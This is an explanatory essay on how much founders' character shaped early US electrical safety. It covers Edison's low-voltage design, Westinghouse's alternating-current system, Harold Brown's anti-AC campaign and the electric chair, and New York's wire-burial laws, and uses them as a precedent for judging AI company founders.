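# How much founders' character shapes the safety record of a general-purpose technology: early electricity and AI

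## What would it mean for founders' character to shape a safety record?

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) set out the standard version of this idea in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*. They gave the steam engine and the electric motor as likely past cases and semiconductors as a present one. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists electricity as one, and many people now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to become one.

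General-purpose technologies also hurt people. In the United States between about 1880 and 1920, electric wires killed linemen and passers-by, and faulty wiring burned down buildings. Over the same decades, companies, insurers, cities, courts and unions, often in conflict with one another, worked out how to make electricity safe enough for ordinary houses. People who worry about AI often ask whether the founders of the leading companies are good people. Electrification is the best-documented precedent for judging how much that matters.

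A safety record here means the deaths, injuries and property losses that a technology causes over time, measured where possible relative to how much people use it, so that wider use alone does not make the technology look more dangerous. A founder's character means the values and dispositions that would lead them to act differently from another founder who faced the same incentives.

### Swapping the founder

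That definition of character implies a comparison between what happened under a founder and what would have happened under another competent person with the same patents, investors, customers and laws. The effect of the founder's character is the difference in deaths or losses between the two. A founder, whether admirable or unpleasant, may make no difference if anyone in that position would have done the same.

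Historians have long argued about a broader version of this question. *Do Individuals Matter in the Shape and Direction of Technological Change?* (2025), by the historian G. Pascal Zachary in Technology and Society, contrasts Thomas Carlyle, for whom history was at bottom the work of great men, with the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, to whom "the progress of invention appears impersonal". The arrival of electric light supports Gilfillan's view. At least four Americans (William Sawyer, Moses Farmer, Hiram Maxim and Thomas Edison) were trying to make a practical indoor electric lamp in 1878, and somebody would have sold one. But that leaves open whether somebody else's system would have killed as many people.

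In his doctoral thesis, *The paths of glory* (2011), the political scientist Gautam Mukunda offers a theory of when swapping one leader for another should matter. Most organisations filter their candidates for years before one reaches the top, so the winner closely resembles the runners-up. In a later book, quoted in Fortune's *does experience really count for leaders* (2012), he wrote that removing any one of them "would have little impact". Leaders who bypass the filter can differ greatly from the alternatives, and they can have very large effects, good or bad, if the constraints on them are weak.

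Founders are about as unfiltered as leaders get, since nobody promotes them into the job. Fortune's best-known business example of a tight filter is General Electric, which grew out of Edison's own company. On Mukunda's theory, then, leaders' character is most likely to matter in an industry's founding years, though the result still depends on outside constraints. His evidence is stronger for politics than for business. Historians' rankings of US presidents matched his prediction that unfiltered leaders would cluster at both the top and the bottom. His eight cases from other fields, including business, were leaders whom people already believed to be highly consequential, so they illustrate the theory more than they test it.

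The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken came close to observing such a swap among heads of government. Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?* describes how they collected data on 1,108 leaders from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000 and identified those who had died in office, 65 of natural causes and 12 in accidents. The timing of a fatal heart attack is unrelated to the state of the economy, so a change in growth afterwards is easier to attribute to the leader. Early electricity offers no similar natural experiment, because Edison lived until 1931 and his rival George Westinghouse until 1914. That leaves comparisons between firms, between countries, and between periods of stronger and weaker rules.

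In those comparisons, it is easy to mistake incentives, skill or luck for character. Incentives are the most misleading. Edison's company sold low-voltage equipment, so his warnings about high voltage were good for business whether or not he cared about the victims. Skill matters too, because a conscientious engineer with a poor design may hurt more people than a callous one with a good design. Much also depends on luck, since a falling wire may hit a pedestrian or land on an empty pavement. The strongest evidence of character is a founder making a costly choice that rivals in the same position declined to make, or a profitable one that those rivals refused.

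### Routes from character to harm

Founders' character can affect safety most directly through product design. Someone decides what voltage to send down a street, how thick the insulation should be, and whether to sell a device now or after another year of testing. Elihu Thomson, the engineer behind the Thomson-Houston Electric Company, thought alternating current too dangerous for homes and kept his company from installing it there until it had a safer transformer. That looks like character, though fear of a ruinous accident would also have been a reason to wait.

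Founders' character can also affect safety through what they tell customers, newspapers and legislators about a hazard. An honest warning may save people who were never the firm's customers, while a misleading one can make the public worry about the wrong danger. Historians have judged Edison's campaign against alternating current partly on those grounds.

A leader's attitude to outside rules also affects safety. A company can help an insurer or a city write them, or it can go to court to stop them, as the United States Illuminating Company did when New York tried to move electric wires underground. Of the ways a leader can shape the safety record, this probably has the widest and longest-lasting effect, because a rule binds every firm and can outlast all the founders. That matters especially with a general-purpose technology, because so many others are involved in its use. Edison's company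 could design a generator, but contractors, landlords and other manufacturers decided much of what happened between the generator and the lamp.

### A simple model

*Liability for accidents* (Shavell 2008) sets out a standard economic model of how careful a firm will be. The firm spends x on care. An accident then happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, and does harm h. The expected cost to society is x + p(x)h, which is lowest when one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. A firm that must pay for all the harm it does will choose that level of care out of self-interest alone.

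Most firms do not pay for all of it. Let f be the internalised share, the fraction of the harm that comes back to the firm through liability, insurance premiums, fines or lost sales. Let a be the weight that the firm's leader gives to the harm the firm does not pay for. A leader with a = 0 ignores it, and a leader with a = 1 minds a stranger's uncompensated loss as much as the company's own. The firm then adds precautions until their marginal cost equals w times the marginal harm they prevent, where

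w = f + a(1 − f)

The model is only an illustration, but its formula has a precedent in Gilbert and Hayashi's *Do Good Citizens Need Good Laws?* They study a driver who may hit a pedestrian, must pay damages D if she does, and sympathises with the pedestrian to a degree α. Her expected cost is x + p(x)(D + αh − αD). If D = fh and α = a, the last bracket becomes wh.

If institutions are strong (f = 0.9), replacing an indifferent leader with one who gives half weight to unpaid harm (raising a from 0 to 0.5) raises w from 0.90 to 0.95. If institutions are weak (f = 0.1), the same replacement raises w from 0.10 to 0.55. The effect of changing a is proportional to 1 − f, so character matters most where institutions are weakest.

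How many accidents that prevents depends on how quickly the returns to precaution diminish. Suppose a firm causes 10,000/x thousand dollars of harm a year when it spends x thousand dollars on care. The total of spending and harm is lowest when the firm spends $100,000 and causes $100,000 of harm.

| Internalised share f | Leader's weight a | w | Spending on care ($ thousand) | Harm caused ($ thousand) |
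|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 95 | 105 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 97 | 103 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 32 | 316 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 74 | 135 |

The better leader cuts harm by 57 per cent under weak institutions and by less than 3 per cent under strong ones. An indifferent leader who pays for nine-tenths of the harm does less damage than a half-caring leader who pays for a tenth. This ranking does not depend on the invented harm curve, because the first leader takes 0.90 of the harm into account and the second only 0.55.

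Several things push f below 1. An injurer may be unable to pay for the harm, or may never be sued. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists both among the factors in choosing between lawsuits and regulation. If victims can trace the responsible firm half the time, and its assets then cover four-fifths of the loss, f is 0.4. The cost of going to court lowers f further, because nobody sues over a loss smaller than the legal bill.

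Insurance can encourage or discourage care. An insurer that can observe a firm's precautions will charge a premium equal to the expected harm, p(x)h, so the firm saves money by being careful. When the insurer cannot observe them, full cover removes the firm's reason to take care, so inspection matters as much as the policy itself. Under negligence law, a firm that meets the court's standard of care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. This gives the firm a reason to be careful but also, as Shavell points out, a reason to do too much of the risky activity. An electric company of the 1880s, for example, would have had reason to string too many miles of properly insulated wire.

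The formula also assumes that compensation can ease the conscience. Gilbert and Hayashi describe another driver, who hates causing harm even when the victim is compensated. For her, w = f + a, so raising a by 0.5 adds 0.5 to w however strong the institutions are. Which version fits better probably depends on the harm. Money may more or less make up for a burned warehouse, but it can't make up for a lineman's death. The argument that strong institutions make character redundant is therefore safer for fires than for deaths. Even with the second kind of conscience, though, the imaginary firm above would cut its harm by 59 per cent at f = 0.1 and by only 20 per cent at f = 0.9, because the first precautions prevent the most harm.

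This model leaves out competition. A founder who spends more on safety may lose customers to a cheaper rival, and controls only one firm. If that firm causes a quarter of the industry's harm, cutting its harm by 57 per cent lowers the total by about 14 per cent. The model also leaves out ignorance. Neither a high f nor a high a helps much when nobody yet knows what makes a wire deadly, though a leader who cares may look harder for the answer. Perhaps the largest omission is that leaders can change f. A leader who helps to pass a rule that raises f from 0.1 to 0.6 raises w in every firm run by an indifferent leader, and by more than putting a half-caring leader in charge of that firm would. A leader who blocks such a rule does corresponding damage. How large f is for AI companies is a separate and disputed question.

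### How electricity hurts people

Voltage pushes charge through a wire, current is the resulting flow, and resistance opposes it. Current in amperes equals voltage in volts divided by resistance in ohms. A person gets a shock when their body completes a circuit, usually by touching a live wire and the ground at the same time. NIOSH's *Electrical Safety*, a training manual from the US institute for workplace safety research, puts the resistance of dry skin at 100,000 ohms or more and wet skin at perhaps 1,000. At 110 volts, dry hands therefore let through about one milliampere (a thousandth of an ampere), which feels like a faint tingle. Wet hands let through 110 milliamperes, enough to stop a person's breathing and possibly kill them. At 600 volts, the current through the body can reach 4 amperes.

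A fire can start without such a voltage, from an overheated wire or ordinary sparking at a switch. Fuses help by breaking the circuit when too much current flows. But the typical fuses in the NIOSH manual open at 15 amperes or more, about 150 times a current that can kill in two seconds, so a building could have good protection against fire and almost none against shock.

The first electric lights that most Americans saw were arc lamps, in which current jumps a gap between two carbon rods. They were far too bright for a living room. The Library of Congress (2024) repeats an estimate of 4,000 candles for one lamp by the inventor Charles Brush. Companies usually wired street lamps in series, one after another on a single loop, so the voltages added up. At about 50 volts a lamp, sixty lamps needed about 3,000 volts, carried on overhead wires. Incandescent lamps, in which current heats a thin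 filament until it glows, were suitable for indoor use. Edison's system supplied them at about 110 volts and let customers switch each one separately.

Edison used direct current (DC), which flows one way. Alternating current (AC) reverses direction many times a second. Its great advantage is that a transformer can easily change its voltage, as the Department of Energy's *The War of the Currents* (2014) explains. Raising the voltage tenfold cuts the current needed for the same power to a tenth, and the heat lost in the wires to a hundredth. Edison's first New York station lit one square mile. He estimated that covering Manhattan below Central Park would take 36 such stations, according to *AC vs. DC* on ETHW, an online history of engineering. Westinghouse could put one large AC station outside a city, send the power in at high voltage, and lower the voltage near the customer.

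The voltages that made electricity cheap to send were also the most dangerous to touch. Many arc-lighting circuits carried direct current at thousands of volts, so high voltage did not always mean alternating current, though the two are easily confused.

### The main people and bodies, 1879 to 1918

- **1879:** Charles Brush demonstrates arc lighting in Cleveland. Thomas Edison makes a successful carbon-filament lamp in October.
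- **1880:** Wabash, Indiana, becomes the first American town with electric lighting, from four Brush lamps on its courthouse.
- **1881:** The New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of fire insurers, issues some of the earliest wiring rules.
- **1882:** Edison's Pearl Street station opens in New York.
- **1886:** George Westinghouse founds Westinghouse Electric to compete with Edison, using alternating current.
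- **1888:** Harold P. Brown, an electrical engineer, begins a public campaign against alternating current with technical help from Edison's company.
- **1891:** Electrical workers form the national union that becomes the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers.
- **1892:** Edison's company merges with Thomson-Houston to form General Electric.
- **1894:** William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, starts the insurers' testing laboratory that becomes Underwriters Laboratories.
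- **1897:** Insurers, engineers and other trade bodies agree on the first National Electrical Code.
- **1901:** Congress creates the National Bureau of Standards, a federal measurement laboratory that later writes a safety code for electric utilities and their workers.
- **1918:** Engineering societies found the American Engineering Standards Committee to coordinate national standards.

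## What did Edison and Westinghouse themselves do for electrical safety?

Edison designed his lighting system so that nobody who touched it would be exposed to high voltage. The station he opened at Pearl Street in lower Manhattan in 1882 supplied direct current at 110 volts. According to *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems*, a 1992 article in Material History Review, he chose that voltage because higher ones made his lamps unsteady and shocks stronger. He wired the lamps in parallel, each connected across the same pair of wires, so adding lamps drew more current but did not require a higher voltage, as it did with arc lamps wired in series.

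Edison's workers laid copper conductors in iron tubes under the streets. The first district needed more than 15 miles of tube. Most other companies hung their wires on poles. A buried main could not fall on a pedestrian, or drop across a telephone wire and carry a dangerous voltage into an office, and no lineman had to climb past it. City inspection did little to improve the work. In *Thomas Alva Edison* (1929), an admiring biography, Edison recalls that the Commissioner of Public Works made him take on five inspectors at $5 a day each, who appeared only on Saturday afternoons to collect their pay.

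Low voltage did much less to prevent fires, because a fault at 110 volts can still draw a very large current. Edison's protection against fires was the "safety catch", or fuse, a short piece of metal that melts before the wires get hot enough to ignite a wall. In November 1881, the year New York's fire insurers issued their first wiring rules, he wrote to his colleague Edward Johnson that the fuse was "growing in importance every day here". Fuses soon became standard in electrical installations.

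They did not prevent every accident. In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* (1889), Edison himself reported that two of the company's underground conductors touched near the corner of William and Wall Streets. The current melted the wires, several feet of iron tube, and the paving stones for three or four feet around.

### Safety, gas and copper

Edison had business reasons for most of his safety work. He feared that one serious accident would ruin his chance of getting electric light into homes, and any competent founder selling to nervous householders would have feared the same.

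He was also competing with gas. Before he built the station, his men walked the district until two or three in the morning counting lit gas jets, then went from house to house to learn what each customer used and paid. Commonplace, an online history journal, describes hundreds of pages of notes on the gas industry. Andrew Hargadon and Yellowlees Douglas argue in a 2001 article, summarised in AcaWiki's *When innovations meet institutions*, that he made his system resemble gas so that people would accept it. Like gas, Edison's electricity came from a central works through buried mains and a meter, and his early lamps were about as bright as a gas jet. On their account, he buried his mains partly because customers and officials expected a utility's mains to be underground.

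The price of copper also shaped the design. For a given percentage of power lost on the way, the weight of copper a company needs is proportional to

P × L² / V²

where P is the power it delivers, L the distance and V the voltage. Doubling the distance quadruples the copper. Sending power at 110 volts takes about 83 times as much copper as sending it equally far at 1,000. Conductors that thick were too heavy to hang from poles, and even Edison's biography concedes that he had to put them underground.

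Edison worked hard to reduce the copper his system needed without raising the voltage at the lamp. In his "feeder and main" system, heavy feeder cables carried current from the station to points around the network, and customers connected only to the lighter mains. In a model of 36 city blocks that his side later built for a court case, this cut the copper from 803,250 pounds to 128,739. His three-wire system of 1883 let two 110-volt circuits share a return wire, with 220 volts between the outer wires but only 110 across each lamp. This extended the economic range from about one mile to perhaps six.

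Edison's refusal to run indoor lamps on high-voltage street circuits is better evidence of his character. Some arc-lighting companies offered such lamps, which saved a great deal of copper but brought thousands of volts into hotels and shops. His refusal is still only partial evidence, because turning off one lamp on such a circuit upset the others, so he would have had reason to avoid the arrangement even if it had been safe.

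### High voltage over the street

Arc lighting companies strung their wires above the pavements with only a thin covering of cotton soaked in a "weather-proof" compound. The trade called it "underwriters" wire because fire insurers had approved it, but after repeated deaths people began to call it "undertakers" wire. Edison calculated that forty arc lamps on one circuit needed 2,000 volts. Splitting them into four circuits of ten would be safer, because each circuit needed only 500 volts, but it would take two and a half times as much copper, and the companies preferred the cheaper wiring.

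George Westinghouse's alternating-current system also put high voltage in the street. In a letter to the New York Post in December 1888, he wrote that the mains carried 1,000 volts and the wires in the house 50 or less. A transformer lowered the voltage using two coils of wire around an iron core. Alternating current in the first coil produces a changing magnetic field, which drives a current in the second. If the second coil has a twentieth as many turns as the first, the voltage falls to a twentieth.

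Others invented the parts of Westinghouse's alternating-current system. The historian Hughes (1958), in *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current*, traces the transformer to Gaulard and Gibbs and the early generators to the German firm Siemens and Halske. Stanley (1912), in *Alternating Current Development in America*, recalled building the first American plant of this kind at Great Barrington, Massachusetts. By his account, a trusted expert advised Westinghouse against alternating current, and Westinghouse committed himself fully only after seeing the plant work.

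Indoors, Westinghouse's customers had less than half the voltage that Edison's did. But if the insulation between the transformer's coils failed, or lightning broke through it, the street voltage could reach a lamp that somebody was holding. Westinghouse wrongly wrote that the street current could never "by any possibility" enter the house. Because of the same risk, Elihu Thomson did not let his company start selling transformer systems until 1887. Westinghouse had opened his first commercial station, in Buffalo, in November 1886. The delay was a year or so at most, but it is a rare case in which two founders faced the same hazard and only one waited.

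Westinghouse had made his fortune from a safety device, the railway air brake, which complicates the impression above that he was careless. Before he introduced it in 1869, brakemen stopped a train by running along the roofs and turning a handwheel on each car. His improved version of the early 1870s kept air under pressure in a pipe along the train and applied the brakes when the pressure dropped, so the train stopped automatically if a hose burst or the train broke in two. *A Biography of George Westinghouse* (Prout, 1921) describes his career from the viewpoint of an engineer who had long worked for him.

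Westinghouse's air brake is good evidence that he understood how to make a machine fail safely. It is weaker evidence about his character, because better brakes also let railways run faster and heavier trains, and the railways paid him well for them. Usselman points out in *From Novelty to Utility* that Westinghouse sold equipment to railways and industrial firms, while Edison sold novelties to rich city dwellers. Railways had engineers who could judge what they were buying, but a family with a transformer outside the window did not. Even so, many freight railways did without air brakes until Congress required them in 1893.

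### The campaign against alternating current

Early in 1888 the Edison Electric Light Company published an 83-page attack on its competitors, *A warning from the Edison Electric Light Co*, signed by its president, Edward Johnson. Most of it concerns patents and the return investors could expect, and about two pages cover danger. Johnson put the safe limit at 250 to 300 volts, citing evidence given to a committee of the British House of Commons, and wrote that reversing the current made high voltage enormously more destructive. He expected legislators to ban such systems if they did not fail first. He also described, correctly, how a damaged transformer could let the street voltage indoors. He wrote that his own company's current had never killed anyone.

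Harold P. Brown made the argument publicly that June in a letter to the New York Post. He attacked high-voltage alternating current but opposed a ban on the "pulsating" current that arc companies used, wanting officials to enforce strict conditions on it instead. He was an odd advocate for low voltage, because between 1885 and 1890 he took out several patents for running indoor lamps from high-voltage arc circuits, though he maintained that he had never meant those voltages for homes.

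Edison lent Brown his laboratory and an assistant, Arthur Kennelly. On 30 July 1888, at Columbia College in New York, Brown gave a large dog a series of direct-current shocks and then killed it with alternating current at about 300 volts. Because the earlier shocks had weakened the dog, nobody could tell how much each current had contributed to its death. P. H. Van der Weyde criticized the experiments in detail before the National Electric Light Association, the industry's trade body. Its members then unanimously passed a resolution that neither current was dangerous, a claim at least as inaccurate as any of Brown's.

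In December, Brown killed calves and a horse at Edison's laboratory, partly to answer the objection that dogs are much smaller than people. Westinghouse replied in his letter to the Post that Brown had chosen the contact points so that the current passed through the brain and spinal cord, and had wetted them to lower the resistance, whereas in most accidents current enters through a hand. The criticism was fair, because showing how to kill an animal efficiently is little evidence of how often a chance contact would kill a person.

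But Westinghouse later claimed that alternating current was less dangerous than direct current, and that people in ordinary health could withstand more than 1,000 volts without lasting harm. He cited survivors, including a wireman who had held on to the wires for three minutes and later returned to work, but this evidence left out the men who had died. This may have been the most dangerous public claim in the dispute, because linemen were the people most likely to act on it. Franklin Pope, an engineer who had worked for Westinghouse and written in favour of alternating current, died in an accident with it in 1895.

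The Edison company helped Brown reach officials. Its secretary and treasurer, Frank Hastings, wrote to Edison in January 1889 that Brown's circular had gone to mayors, members of city governments, insurers and leading businessmen in every American town of more than 5,000 people. A month later, he wrote to Brown with the names of Missouri's state officers and asked him to send each of them a pamphlet.

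Brown and the company wanted legal limits on voltage. Scranton, Pennsylvania, hired Brown as an expert on its arc lights, and he recommended an ordinance capping alternating current just as the local Brush company was preparing to install it. In February 1890 Virginia's legislature considered a similar statewide bill, which did not pass. Opponents noted that only two of the fourteen Virginia towns with electricity were customers of the Edison system. A cap would have made nearly all the others rebuild their systems, at almost no cost to Edison.

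The campaign's most notorious episode was New York's adoption of the electric chair. The state authorised Brown to buy the generators, and he wanted Westinghouse machines so that the public would associate Westinghouse's current with killing. In March 1889, Hastings wrote to Edison that he had been trying for a week to "buy, borrow or steal" one. The Thomson-Houston company, which by then sold alternating-current equipment itself, helped Brown against their common rival. That August the New York Sun exposed the arrangement by publishing 45 letters that Brown said had been stolen from his desk. William Kemmler became the first person to die in the chair in August 1890.

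### Edison's own part

By 1888 Edison had little to do with running the companies that bore his name, and he used this as a reason not to engage with Westinghouse. In June, two days after Brown's first public attack, Westinghouse sent him a conciliatory letter. He blamed troublemakers for the ill feeling between the two companies, recalled a friendly visit to Edison's old laboratory at Menlo Park and invited him to Pittsburgh. Edison replied courteously that laboratory work took up all his time and that he had no part in directing the company's business policy.

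Edison was more involved than that suggests. In November 1887, Alfred Southwick, a member of the commission that recommended the electric chair, wrote to ask him what machinery to use. Edison replied in December, before the pamphlet appeared and before Brown was involved. He wrote that he would gladly join an effort to abolish capital punishment, but that while it lasted the state should use the quickest method. He said the most effective machines were alternating-current ones, "manufactured principally in the country by Mr. Geo. Westinghouse". Southwick had asked for a practical recommendation, but Edison could have given one without naming his competitor.

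In March 1889 Edison signed a testimonial to help Brown win over the mayor of Scranton. On 27 March, ten days after requesting the testimonial, Brown wrote again to ask Edison to approve a plan to buy Westinghouse generators for the prisons and use one in a public efficiency test. Brown needed $5,000, and the work would appear to be Thomson-Houston's. He explained that the company's officers would not proceed without Edison, and that "a word from you will carry it through".

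The Thomas A. Edison Papers project at Rutgers University says in an essay that Edison's companies, "but not Edison himself", played a crucial role in obtaining the generator for Kemmler's execution. That is hard to accept given Brown's letter of 13 May, in which he thanked Edison for a note to Johnson that had allowed him to arrange the matter, and reported that he had supplied the state with Westinghouse machines. Edison read the letter, since he wrote instructions to Kennelly in its margin. The note to Johnson might have dealt mainly with the efficiency test, but Brown had raised both projects with Edison in the same request. That June, Kennelly advised Brown on how to answer the objection that electrocution would burn the prisoner, and wrote that he was doing so at Edison's request.

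The most damaging document is a letter from Edison to the Edison General Electric Company, dated 30 October 1889. The company was considering an alternating-current system by the inventor Elmer Sperry, but Edison wanted one that copied Westinghouse's as closely as possible. If the two were practically the same, he explained, "our condemnation of our own apparatus would carry with it condemnation of theirs". The company would offer the equipment to the public but avoid selling it if possible.

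At almost the same time, Edison wrote in the North American Review that he had persuaded the company not to offer alternating current to the public, and that it would never do so with his consent. He must have misrepresented his policy in the letter, the article, or both.

Still, the letter does not show that he secretly thought alternating current was safe. The Edison Papers essay calls some of his motives plainly self-serving but credits him with two sincere beliefs, that alternating current does more damage to living tissue and that high voltage has no place in public streets. His managers had bought patents for a complete alternating-current system, and he had his protest recorded in the minutes. In July 1888, when a businessman wrote to ask whether he could compete with Westinghouse's system, Edison noted on the man's letter that he was preparing a direct-current transformer instead.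 He was giving up sales that others in his company wanted to make. He seems to have acted from conviction, or perhaps stubbornness about his own invention, and to have been willing to deceive customers for its sake.

### Was Edison right about the danger?

After the lineman John Feeks died in public in October 1889, the editor of the North American Review telegraphed Edison to ask for three or four hundred words on making street wires safe. In a follow-up preserved in Edison's letter confirming the telegrams, the editor warned that if the article missed the next issue, "the public will probably have forgotten too much". Edison set out his case in a ten-page article.

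In them he called direct current below 200 volts harmless and wrote that alternating current at 1,000 volts or more meant "instantaneous death". He wanted to cap direct current at 600 or 700 volts and ban alternating current. He cited the French physiologist d'Arsonval, who had found that alternating current killed animals above 120 volts, while direct current at 420 volts killed only when the experimenter interrupted it repeatedly.

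Edison was right that alternating current is more dangerous than direct current. According to modern estimates in the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 60479, a ten-second shock of about 80 milliamperes of alternating current has an even chance of causing ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping. Direct current takes about 300 milliamperes to produce the same risk, though the difference largely disappears in shocks shorter than about a fifth of a second. Alternating current also clamps a hand to a wire at around 10 milliamperes, as Edison described, while steady direct current has no comparable effect at such low levels.

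But voltage matters more than the type of current. The table below uses a body resistance of 1,000 ohms, roughly that of a person with wet skin, and compares each current with the modern even-chance figure for its type.

| Circuit | Current through the body (milliamperes) | Multiple of the even-chance figure |
|---|---|---|
| Edison lamp, 110 volts DC | 110 | 0.4 |
| Edison outer wires, 220 volts DC | 220 | 0.7 |
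| Westinghouse house wiring, 50 volts AC | 50 | 0.6 |
| Arc-lighting circuit, 2,000 volts DC | 2,000 | 6.7 |
| Westinghouse street main, 1,000 volts AC | 1,000 | 12.5 |

These figures are rough, because resistance varies with the skin, the voltage and the path through the body. But they show that the two companies' indoor supplies were about equally dangerous as long as the transformer worked, and that either could harm someone with wet hands. Both kinds of street wire could easily kill. Edison exaggerated when he described death as instantaneous and certain, since many people survive such shocks when their skin is dry or the contact is brief. Banning only alternating current would have left the overhead arc wires just as deadly.

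The death counts do not show which system killed more people. Edison wrote of nearly a hundred deaths but did not divide them among the four kinds of current he had listed. In a letter to Edison in November 1889, Brown estimated that high-voltage alternating current had killed 40 people, but by 1890 his public figure was 30. Westinghouse's agents investigated those 30 deaths and found one that alternating current might have caused. Each side counted deaths differently, and nobody adjusted the counts for each system's miles of wire or hours of service.

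Edison's most surprising claim was that burying high-voltage wires would make them more dangerous. He argued that no known insulation could hold such voltages for long, and that a leaking cable would pass its current to telephone and low-voltage wires in the same conduit, and so into houses. The claim was surprising because he had insisted on underground mains from the start. According to his biography, he even advised New York's wiring commission, free of charge, to insulate its wires and run them through iron pipe under the street.

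Edison's objection had some basis in experience. In 1887 he had complained to John Kruesi, who made his underground tubes, that the insulation was failing at 1,200 volts because of air bubbles in the compound. But the accident he used to frighten his readers, the molten paving at William and Wall Streets, had happened on his own 110-volt mains, and it showed how much energy a low-voltage network could release into a fault. Sebastian Ferranti, an English engineer who was then building a 10,000-volt station at Deptford, outside London, co-wrote a reply to the article for a British journal, whose editor warned Edison about it in a letter of December 1889. Edison had treated a shortcoming of the cables of 1889 as a permanent fact about high voltage, but cables improved, and within a few years Ferranti's insulated mains were carrying 10,000 volts into London.

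Westinghouse answered in the same American magazine, and the New York Times' *Electric lighting can be made safe* reviewed the two articles together on 1 December. Edison's proposal for regulation was better than his physics. He wanted public authorities to limit voltage and send inspectors to check it, as New York already did for steam pressure in boilers, and he praised the British law that let the Board of Trade make binding safety rules. The president of New York's Board of Health had publicly come to support limits and inspection, according to the New York Sun's *Edison Predicted It*. Such a rule would have bound every company, though Edison's own system already met the limit he wanted.

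### Could Edison have changed the outcome?

Alternating current spread anyway. In a 1991 essay, *The Hero and the Herd in Technological History*, the economic historian Paul David used the episode to ask when a single person can redirect a technology. The hero is the famous inventor, and the herd is the buyers, investors and engineers who follow one another. David's answer depends on path dependence, the tendency of early events to fix a later outcome. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, defines a path-dependent process more exactly as one whose long-run results depend on its own history. He adds that such a process can be predictable and need not end with the worse technology.

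Suppose each town that wants electric light scores a direct-current station at 10 and an alternating-current station at 12. The town then adds 0.1 for every station of the same kind already running elsewhere, since a popular system has cheaper parts and more engineers who understand it. If 19 direct-current stations are running when alternating current appears, direct current scores 11.9, and the next town chooses alternating current at 12. The town after that compares 12.1 with 11.9, and the gap widens with every sale. If 21 direct-current stations are running instead, direct current scores 12.1, so the next town and every later one choose it, even though alternating current is the better system.

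A founder who can win over two extra towns at that moment decides which system the whole country uses. Later, the same effort has almost no effect. Once alternating current has 50 stations to direct current's 19, it leads 17 to 11.9, and switching two towns to direct current only narrows that lead to 16.8 to 12.1.

Buyers were already turning to alternating current when Brown began his campaign. Westinghouse claimed orders for 48,000 lamps in October 1888, while the Edison company had reported selling 44,000 for its central stations in a year. These figures come from a rival's advertisement, but Hughes also describes Westinghouse as leading the incandescent lighting business by 1889. Edison probably had his best chance to influence how alternating current developed around 1886, when his company had the stations, the customers and the most famous name in electricity. He could have adopted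 it then and put his reputation behind protected transformers and better cable. By insisting on a ban, he gave up most of his influence over how other companies built alternating-current systems.

The contest was in one respect less winner-takes-all than the example, because the rotary converter, a spinning machine that turns alternating current into direct current, let a company generate power far away, send it at high voltage and feed it into an existing direct-current network. Charles Bradley, a former Edison employee, patented one in October 1888, according to SparkNotes. David and Julie Ann Bunn called such a device a gateway technology. In the example, it removes most of the bonus for choosing what other towns have chosen, so 12 beats 10 whatever the head start. It also gave the owners of direct-current stations much less reason to resist alternating current. Direct current remained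 common in city networks until the First World War.

David read Edison's resistance to alternating current as a sensible way to protect the value of his direct-current business while he moved his money and attention elsewhere. Merger talks with Thomson-Houston may have begun as early as 1889. When the merger created General Electric in 1892, Edison left the lighting industry, and the new company began making alternating-current equipment almost at once.

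Edison's departure is the closest this history comes to replacing one founder with another in the same firm. It suggests that his convictions had held a large manufacturer back from alternating current for several years. That delay probably had little effect on how many people the wires killed, because towns that wanted the cheaper system had been buying it from Westinghouse and Thomson-Houston all along.

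## What did cities and courts force electric companies to do?

In 1884 the New York legislature ordered companies to bury all telegraph, telephone and electric-light wires in any city of 500,000 people or more. The deadline was 1 November 1885, after which city governments were to remove any wires still above the streets. Most of the wires stayed up, and New York City did not seriously begin clearing them until late 1889, after a series of deaths and a court ruling.

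Hanging a wire overhead cost far less than burying an insulated cable, according to an online history of the blizzard of 1888 from the City University of New York (CUNY). The companies rarely shared poles, so each new competitor added its own. By 1886, more than 1,500 arc lamps lit New York. Whenever the city ordered companies to bury their wires, businessmen such as Jay Gould, who ran the telegraph company Western Union, won court injunctions to block the order.

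The first law also required something nobody could do in the time allowed. In *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant* (1889), the ruling that eventually broke the deadlock, Van Brunt described compliance as a recognised impossibility. *Entrepreneurs and Technological Change*, a Business History Conference paper, counts more than 1,250 inventions that Americans patented between 1871 and 1910 to solve the practical problems of putting wires underground. Most came from people in related businesses, such as cable makers and paving contractors, and independent inventors played a smaller part. Much of the necessary technology therefore came from firms that expected cities to force someone to buy it.

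A second law, in 1885, created a Board of Commissioners of Electrical Subways ("subway" then meant a conduit for cables). Its three members could approve a company's plan for conduits. If nobody offered a suitable plan within 60 days, they had to devise one and could make every company use it. They could also exempt thinly settled streets and places where burying wires was impractical. In 1887 the legislature added the mayor to the board and renamed it the Board of Electrical Control. Once a street's subway was ready, the board would give the companies 90 days to move their wires into it and take down their poles, and the city would remove anything left.

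The 1887 law also banned overhead wires that lacked the board's permission, and the city enforced this even against single customers. *Dowley v. Schiffer* was a lawsuit over one lighting contract. The company had supplied a building for about six weeks when the commissioner of public works had the connection cut because it ran above ground without a permit.

The companies challenged these laws and lost. New York's highest court upheld the 1885 act, and other courts rejected challenges to the 1887 act from the United States Illuminating Company and Western Union. But the wires stayed up during the litigation.

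### The city as a customer

The city had a financial reason to tolerate overhead wires, because it was buying the light and light from buried wires would have cost more. The City Record's *Gas Commission*, the official minutes of the officers who awarded the lighting contracts, lists the prices companies asked in March 1889. The Brush company asked 35 cents a night for a lamp on an overhead wire and 65 cents for one supplied through an underground conduit, and the East River company asked 35 and 68 cents. That month, the commission's secretary reported that the year's budget would cover only the existing electric lamps at existing prices.

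The commission advertised for new bids that summer. In July, Brush asked only 10 cents extra for a subway lamp and East River only 9. The cost of using a conduit is unlikely to have fallen by two-thirds in four months, so the companies had probably raised their March prices a good deal as a bargaining tactic.

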